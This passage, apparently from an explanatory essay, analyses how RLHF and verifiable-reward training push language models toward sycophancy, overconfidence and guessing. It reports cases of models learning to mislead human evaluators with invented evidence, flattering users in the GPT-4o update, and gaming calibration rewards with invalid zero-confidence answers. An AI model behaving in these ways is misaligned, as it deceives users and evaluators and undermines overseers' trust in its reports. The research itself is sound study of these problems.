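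Martínez then makes the best smell depend on the colour of the tree's bark, which some bark beetles use along with smell to choose a host. In his model, the best smell is at 0.2 on the scale for dark bark and 0.8 for light bark, and the two kinds of tree are equally common. A system that tunes its smell signals to light bark alone earns 0.40, and one that tries to mark both peaks as good earns 0.44. A system that reports smells in their true order, and lets a later stage pick the low end for dark bark and the high end for light bark, earns 0.66. Some of this gain comes from using bark colour, which the other two systems ignore when they choose. But the smell signal can only be combined with bark colour in this way if it has not already been reduced to a rating of good or bad. The advantage disappears when the two peaks are less than about 0.15 apart, because a single rating of each smell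 then suits both kinds of tree.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) varied the number of goals in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They imagine a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. If the frog sees very fresh and very salty pools only as "bad for eggs", it can't tell which ones have the best food.

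Their simulated agents saw 11 ordered resources in two colours. Each agent kept the same colours for every task, but it knew the current payoffs and could work out which colour was worth more. A thousand agents evolved for 1,500 generations, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each number of tasks. An order-keeping system came to dominate in 8% of runs with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

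The variety of tasks mattered more than their number. With only two tasks, truthful perception won about 10% of the time when the payoffs were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth. These simulations model Nozick's idea of robust success.

The result depends on perception staying fixed when goals change. If the frog saw the pool differently when laying eggs than when hungry, each view could be distorted to suit its purpose. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision does not change with goals in this way. For example, two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we measure them. But they acknowledge that the general claim is controversial and make their argument conditional on it. They also note that a system able to perceive more dimensions than it has tasks could use a separate distorted dimension for each task.

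Angelucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. When the environment changes in their model, organisms with at least partly accurate perception do better.

A mathematical preprint by Dalla Riva, *Between Interface and Truth*, explains why both camps got the results they did. It defines the distance between two states of the world by how differently the tasks treat them:

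$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\bigr]$$

Here *f*(*w*) is the value of state *w* for task *f*, and the average is over all tasks, weighted by importance. If the distance is zero, the two states have the same value for every task that matters, and a fixed perceptual system can merge them without losing payoff. If it is above zero, merging them causes errors on some task. A system with enough percepts does best by keeping every distinction that some task needs, and extra tasks can only add to those distinctions. In Hoffman's case there is a single task, so the only distinctions worth keeping are differences in its payoff.

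This theory therefore predicts accuracy only where the tasks require it. If no task requires the system to tell two states apart, selection does nothing to stop it from confusing them. If the system has too few percepts to keep every distinction, it loses the ones that matter least to its tasks, even if they are important to other people.

### Why capable agents need a model of the world

Evolutionary models are used to study how selection affects perception, while researchers working on artificial agents have asked what we can infer about an agent from its success. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can react to the world itself. Two theorems from Google DeepMind set limits on that view.

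*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision after observing part of its environment, which is a network of causes and effects. Someone intervenes on this network, for example by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, and the agent has to choose well under the new conditions. If it chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal network behind its payoff, including the probabilities.

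The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose intervention 1 makes one action best and intervention 2 makes another best. As a mixture of the two shifts gradually from the first to the second, the agent must switch at some point, and that point depends on the probabilities in the network. Enough of these switching points determine all the probabilities in the network. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed network has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links.

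The theorem's conditions are strict. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers prediction and diagnosis but not steering a robot. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except a few finely balanced ones where a cause makes no difference to the average payoff. The goal stays fixed, and only the environment changes.

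*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the environment the same and varies the goals. The agent acts repeatedly, and its actions do change the state of the environment. The goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between two such sequences. A "world model" here means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

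A lever that sometimes opens a gate illustrates the proof. Give the agent a choice between two goals for a series of pulls: the gate opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent goes for whichever is more likely. By raising *k* until the agent changes its choice, an observer can tell roughly how often the lever works without ever pulling it. If the agent achieves goals of up to *n* steps, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction *δ*, the error in each recovered probability *P* is at most

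$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an agent plans as well as possible over 51 steps, a transition probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.1. Longer goals make the estimate more accurate, even for an agent that often fails. But when the true probability is 0.01, the maximum error is about 0.02, so the guarantee allows an estimate of zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that such an agent knows about rare events, even very harmful ones.

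Richens and colleagues also prove that the result depends on the agent having long-term goals. It fails for an agent that optimises only for the next step, whose choices can be optimal without letting an observer infer anything definite about the transition probabilities.

The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change. The agent must be able to see the whole state. In practice, success on every goal does not seem necessary. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely on some goals. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with longer goals at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only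 part of the state or act partly at random, and needs only goals that combine two alternatives.

The model recovered in Richens and colleagues' theorem predicts what happens next. The good regulator theorem of 1970 does not guarantee this, although it is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the older theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every state.

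The theorem's implications for belief are less clear. It shows that someone else could extract an accurate model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they do not show that the agent uses such a model to plan, or what it knows. An agent could in principle pass the test and still make false statements, because the theorem concerns its actions towards goals and not its reports. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts consistently with its own picture of the world, whether or not it succeeds. The same procedure then recovers that picture, which may be wrong. The accuracy of the recovered model therefore depends on the agent's success in the environment, not on its consistency.

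### How varied decisions fix a probability

In the snake example, storing a probability separately from the decision allows the walker's belief to be accurate but doesn't ensure that it is. If the walker's only decision is whether to flee, any stored probability above about 1% leads to flight, so a walker who puts the chance of a snake at 90% does exactly as well as one who puts it at 10%.

Now suppose that on some days the walker collects snakes. A search gains 1 if there is a snake and loses 1 if there is not, so searching is worthwhile only when the probability of a snake is above 50%. The belief of 90% now causes losses, and the walker needs a belief between 1% and 50% to act correctly on both kinds of day. Every further decision with a different threshold narrows the range. The simpler animal, which registers "snake" at every rustle, has no output that works for both.

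We can take this to its limit. Imagine a large set of decisions with thresholds *c* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Acting costs *c* if the event does not happen, and failing to act costs 1 − *c* if it does. Someone who holds probability *q* acts whenever *q* is above *c*. The total loss is

$$\int_0^q c\,dc = \frac{q^2}{2} \ \text{ if the event does not happen,} \qquad \int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \frac{(1-q)^2}{2} \ \text{ if it does.}$$

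This is half the Brier score, which is lowest on average when *q* is the true probability. A varied enough set of practical decisions therefore rewards accurate probabilities just as a proper scoring rule does, even if nobody asks for a probability.

Payoffs favour accuracy when one estimate has to serve decisions with different stakes and the system keeps the estimate separate from the decision. Whether an AI assistant meets the first condition depends on how many different payoffs its training uses, not on how many purposes people use it for. An assistant that recommends televisions, explains medicines and drafts contracts still has a single payoff if its only training score is how satisfied people are at the end of a chat. The chatbot in the shopping experiments did not meet the second condition either. Its claim that a television had 8K resolution both described the product and earned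 the rating, much like the simpler animal's "snake".

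## How training for approval moves answers away from truth

Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot was rated before the television arrived, so a false claim could be rated as highly as a true one. This explains why training did not correct the false claims, but not why it made them so much more common. A mathematical analysis of RLHF shows how training can increase one kind of false statement, agreement with a user's mistaken belief.

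### How reward reweights a model's answers

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider a user who reveals a false belief, for example by suggesting a wrong answer to their own question. Each possible reply either agrees with the belief (*A* = 1) or corrects it (*A* = 0). The paper defines the model's sycophancy as the probability that its reply agrees.

If RLHF finds the best possible trade-off between the reward and the penalty for changing the model, the new probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

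$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here *π*₀ is the probability before training, *r* is the reward and *β* is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. *Z* is the average of *e*<sup>*βr*</sup> over the model's original answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised form, training makes high-reward answers more common and low-reward answers rarer, but it never creates an answer that the model could not have given before.

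The new rate of agreement is the average of *A* × *e*<sup>*βr*</sup> over the original answers, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

The numerator is the covariance between agreeing and the exponential of the reward. Agreement with a false belief therefore rises if and only if agreeing is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the answers the model already gave.

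Suppose that agreeing always earns one point more than correcting. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*<sup>*β*</sup>, with these results:

| Agreement before training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 3 | Pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |

A model that agrees 2% of the time presumably knows the fact better than one that agrees 30% of the time, and it changes much less at low pressure. Shapira and colleagues say that being confident regardless of the user's view "effectively eliminates" the amplification. That is right for weak optimisation, but the table shows that firm knowledge only delays the shift if the pressure keeps increasing. Only the product of the pressure and the reward gap matters here, so halving either would help equally.

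Real rewards vary from answer to answer, which makes the direction of the change harder to predict. Under weak pressure, it depends on each group's average reward, but under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can determine it. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 95% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, earn 4. Agreeing answers then earn only 0.2 on average. If a model starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training lowers that to 26% at pressure 0.5 but raises it to 37% at pressure 1. A developer who checked only that corrections score higher on average would not have predicted the rise.

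### How raters' preferences become a reward for agreement

Optimisation can only amplify a reward gap that already exists. In RLHF, the gap comes from raters' comparisons. Under the standard formula for reward models, it is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction. A gap of 1, as in the table, means that they choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41, which at pressure 3 still raises a model's agreement from 30% to 59%.

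Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the formula fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap is positive if and only if the average log-odds in favour of agreeing is positive. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction count directly. The agreeing answer can win most of these and still get less reward on average. If it wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative and the reward favours correction. Raters who almost unanimously reject a few outrageous falsehoods can therefore cancel out many mild preferences for agreement.

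Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that raters were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may think a supportive answer is kinder to the user, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share a user's false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this, but it matters because a user who clicks "thumbs up" in a chatbot is rating an answer to their own prompt. Hiring separate raters should weaken the effect, but it won't help with misconceptions that users and raters share.

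### Measuring the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user higher than correct information. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because they instructed the model to agree or to correct, these answers may differ from those it would have given without such instructions.

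They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimisation changes agreement. Instead of training a model, they used best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger *N* applies more optimisation pressure. If agreeing answers always scored highest, choosing from eight answers would raise a 30% agreement rate to 94% and a 2% rate to 15%. In the experiment, agreement rose with *N* on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and fell on the others.

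This supports the mechanism and also shows that RLHF can make a model less sycophantic on many questions. The overall effect depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the gaps. Shapira and colleagues made only one comparison with a model fully trained by RLHF, and that model was more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a stricter test on five reward models, including one that led a standard ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the right answer highest when the user had suggested nothing. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The models could pick out the right answers without a suggestion, so these errors did not come from a simple lack of information.

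Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, which is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*<sup>*βr*</sup> over agreeing answers and corrections. In the example with a constant gap of one point, the penalty is exactly 1 at any pressure. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then still agree 30% of the time after training, since the aim is only to prevent an increase. Among all the models that meet this condition, the penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

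Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. They point to Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-*N* selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Using a penalty in training would require a reliable way to detect agreement. This is difficult because people and models can agree by what they leave out, and a model trained to avoid the penalty may find answers that the detector misses.

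A larger difficulty, in my reading of the formula's conditions, would be the need to know which of the user's beliefs are false.

The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so someone has to identify the false beliefs during training. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the reward for agreement without that information, by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

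### Why reward models favour confidence

The covariance formula holds for any feature of an answer, including how confident it sounds. Suppose a model expresses certainty in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so its certainty is a useful signal. If expressing certainty earns one extra point whether the answer is right or wrong, a pressure of 3 raises these figures to 99% and 90%. The model can give the same answers as before, but users can now learn very little from its confidence about which ones to trust.

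Reward models do favour answers that express confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. One reward model favoured the high-confidence copy in 97% of pairs when people had preferred the answer, and in 87% when they had rejected it. In another test, the researchers attached low confidence scores to preferred answers and high scores to rejected ones. The same model picked the preferred answer 41% of the time, down from 92% without confidence scores. A second model, trained directly on preferences, favoured the high-confidence copy in about 60% of pairs.

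Leng and colleagues asked language models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Models gave a range of scores before RLHF but mostly high scores after it.

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models score hedging by comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". When the answer was wrong, all five scored the direct version higher, although they should have favoured the hedged one. Hedging a right answer also made the reward models less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on such scores would earn more reward by stating guesses as facts.

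This bias is easier to correct than the reward for agreement. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in the reward models' internal activity that separates hedged from direct answers. The reward models then favoured direct answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at about 70%.

Leng and colleagues instead retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. With one 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered ECE on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF. The method needs only preferences, not answers known to be correct, so it should work best where people prefer answers because they are right.

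Training can also make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less accurate, even if the model never states a confidence. If a model gives one answer a probability of 70%, and that answer's reward is one point higher than the alternatives', pressure 3 raises the probability to 98%. The extra 28 percentage points are unjustified unless the reward model identifies the right answer more reliably than the model did before training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence of this problem. Leng and colleagues cite it for the finding that RLHF makes models overconfident, and suggest that more concentrated probabilities may be the reason.

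Rewarding agreement does not necessarily spoil a model's calibration in general. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, plus a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the retrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38), and accuracy fell only from 55.6% to 54.9%.

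The paper's title therefore greatly overstates its result. The training was short, and the model often did not give the planted answers at the start, so a longer run might have had a larger effect. The test also measured the probabilities of the answer letters, while the bonus was for confident wording, which a model could learn without much change in those probabilities.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

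Raters may reward agreement and confidence, but training can also reinforce features that nobody thought to look for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with small models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. The researchers then paid experienced readers and programmers to judge 250 outputs from before RLHF and 250 from after it, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

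The researchers used three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers to their own prompts. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because they had seen that people judge programs by writing a few simple tests. In all three cases, people approved more outputs after training, but correctness hardly improved.

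| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

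The reading task had only two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless.

Training had made the outputs harder to check. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument persuaded an evaluator with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing. The wrong programs became more complex and harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some of the programs passed all of them.

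Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for actual correctness, which then improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators with more time or better tools would probably have caught more of the errors, but people rating answers on a public website often spend about a minute on each one.

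### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

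OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A small change in weights can have this effect because only the combined reward gap matters. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a user's false belief 0.5 points lower than correcting it, while users' ratings score agreeing 1 point higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, agreeing scores 0.2 points lower overall, so training reduces it. If the weights are 60% and 40%, agreeing scores 0.1 points higher, so training increases it.

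Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested people liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update.

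The A/B tests were a poor check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users' immediate reactions favour agreeable answers, training on those reactions makes the model more agreeable, and the model will then seem improved when the reactions are measured again. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

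OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the problem the ratings caused. The company promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let doubts about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also changed the training. GPT-5's documentation describes a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

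### How much users prefer agreement

Experiments have since tested users' preferences directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about personal conflicts, where the question is usually whether the user behaved well. It compared 11 models with human advisers and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

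The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. In the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), human responses to general requests for advice endorsed the user's action in 39% of the cases where they took a clear position, while the models did so in 77% to 94%, averaging 87%. The average gap is 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did. A chart caption in The Decoder also gives the gaps in percentage points, from 38 to 55.

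The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and they endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions.

These rates leave out responses that took no clear position, which made up more than half of every model's answers to general requests. If we include them, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of its responses, compared with 12% for humans. Most of the models still endorsed users more often than humans did, but two of the smaller ones did so less often. The size of the difference depends on how we count neutral answers.

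Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure the effect on users. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their behaviour. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

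Such preferences could create the reward gap that Shapira and colleagues describe. But they do not show that users would choose flattery over balanced advice, because the study had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some of its responses may have been unfair, and people's preference for support over blanket criticism is unsurprising.

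Users also seemed to have trouble recognising the bias. In their written comments, 7% of those who talked to the supportive chatbot and 8% of those who talked to the critical one described it as objective or unbiased, a difference not statistically significant. Warning people that advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. If users can't tell that a response is one-sided, they are unlikely to rate it lower for that.

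### How current models perform

Recent models do well on simple tests of sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano, had a sycophancy rate of 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and test, so these tests can no longer show much improvement. The paper still found sycophancy in a test based on personal conflicts. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing in half of the cases where the user was in the wrong, though there were only ten prompts.

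Sycophancy has not fallen steadily from one model generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024. Every model it tested gave users more considerations in favour of their position than against it.

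*FIGS* (2026), the newest study, tested eight models in conversations of several turns. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), the rate of sycophancy failures ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27% of cases. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the rate to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models could evidently give more accurate replies than they did by default.

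The instruction also made models colder. GPT-6 Astra failed by being cold towards the user in 16% of cases, up from 1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 42%, up from 6%. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic model under the ordinary prompt, was already cold in 26% of cases. Anthropic reported a milder trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or dismissive. The trade-off may work in the other direction too. Training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to the title of an April 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026).

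## How training for task success rewards guessing and overclaiming

Training against a program that checks answers removes the reward for flattery, but the usual scoring rewards guessing because it gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

### Why a guess always pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that is asked for someone's birthday but doesn't have the answer. If the model guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

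Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in a paper also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Access to a search engine does not change the result, because some searches fail to settle the question.

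Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points, while a right one still earns 1 and "I don't know" still scores 0. A model with probability *p* of being right should then answer only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

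Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under the usual scoring, where a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, its expected score is 64 if it guesses on the other 40 and 60 if it abstains. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing lowers the expected score to −44, while abstaining still earns 60.

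Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that a single model can adjust its caution to the question. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, developers have to trade errors against refusals, and no imperfect model will suit everyone. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that special tests for hallucination will achieve little while the main rankings reward guessing.

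The standard reward in RLVR has the same form as these benchmarks, so the incentive applies in training too. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. According to the published summary, scoring "I don't know" like an error destroys calibration. The theorem concerns only the choice between answering and abstaining, so it does not establish that claim. A model that says "September 10, though I am almost certainly wrong" would earn exactly as much as one that states the date flatly. The usual reward therefore gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, but experiments are needed to show whether training makes that stated confidence less accurate.

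### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues, whose RLVR model became more accurate on HotpotQA but claimed near-certainty every time, also tested a remedy. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is the usual point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence:

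$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

As in the Brier score, *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. The first term rises with *p*, so the model also does best when it chooses the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model receives an average reward of 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

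The researchers tested each model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a second model to judge its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
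| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered ECE only by raising accuracy. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed, so ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 because the model became more confident. RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR and much better calibrated on both sets of tasks. It also did slightly better than a second model of the same size trained only to predict which of the RLVR model's answers were right.

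The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from asking the model to reflect. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model scored 0.09 without that analysis.

The evidence that RLVR makes calibration *worse* on unfamiliar tasks is weaker. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, RLVR left the ECE on these tasks at 0.48 for OLMo-2 and moved it from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3. Part of RLCR's advantage may come from practice at stating a confidence, since the researchers never trained the RLVR models to do so and obtained one by adding a sentence to the end of the answer. In all three models, RLVR failed to correct a large existing error, while RLCR reduced it by roughly 40% to 60%. That still leaves a high ECE of about 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks.

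The choice of scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it charges the model −log of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. If it replaces the squared error, an honest model's expected reward is

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is −0.30 when *p* is 0.2. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores exactly 0, which is better. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores worse than that deliberately wrong answer. Making right answers worth more points would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the penalty has no upper limit.

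Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small task, where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. Under the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration (an ECE of 0.00) and 0% accuracy. The model trained with the squared error got 34.4% right with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse in this way and reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07, so the risk of collapse seems to depend on how often the model is unsure. Rewarding only calibration did cause a collapse on HotpotQA, again with perfect calibration and no right answers.

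### When calibration improves and accuracy falls

Training may not lead a model to accurate and honest answers, even if those answers earn the highest reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to a 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, peaked at around step 400 and then declined, while its Brier score kept improving. Someone tracking only the Brier score would have missed the decline in accuracy.

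Arora and colleagues note that the reward combines the two quantities, so it need not follow accuracy. Hard problems might suffer most because of how the expected reward is calculated. If a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right, raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR. If the model has a 10% chance of being right but states 40% confidence, lowering its confidence to 10% adds 0.09 under RLCR without improving the answer. On problems the model usually fails, correcting its confidence is therefore the easier way to raise the reward. This is one possible explanation of a decline in one run, and Damani and colleagues saw both parts of the reward rise smoothly on HotpotQA.

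Another approach is to reward the model for not guessing. Arora and colleagues give 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward *c* for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing a change to a database. In theory, the model should fall back whenever its chance of success is below *c*, but ordinary reinforcement learning often produced models that fell back nearly always or nearly never. In a maze with a safe square near the start, a system rewarded 0.3 or more for reaching that square always went there, while one rewarded 0.1 almost never did.

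The reason is that the system learns from comparing outcomes. Once it almost always falls back, it hardly ever succeeds, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the size of the update shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes. They propose maximising a different quantity:

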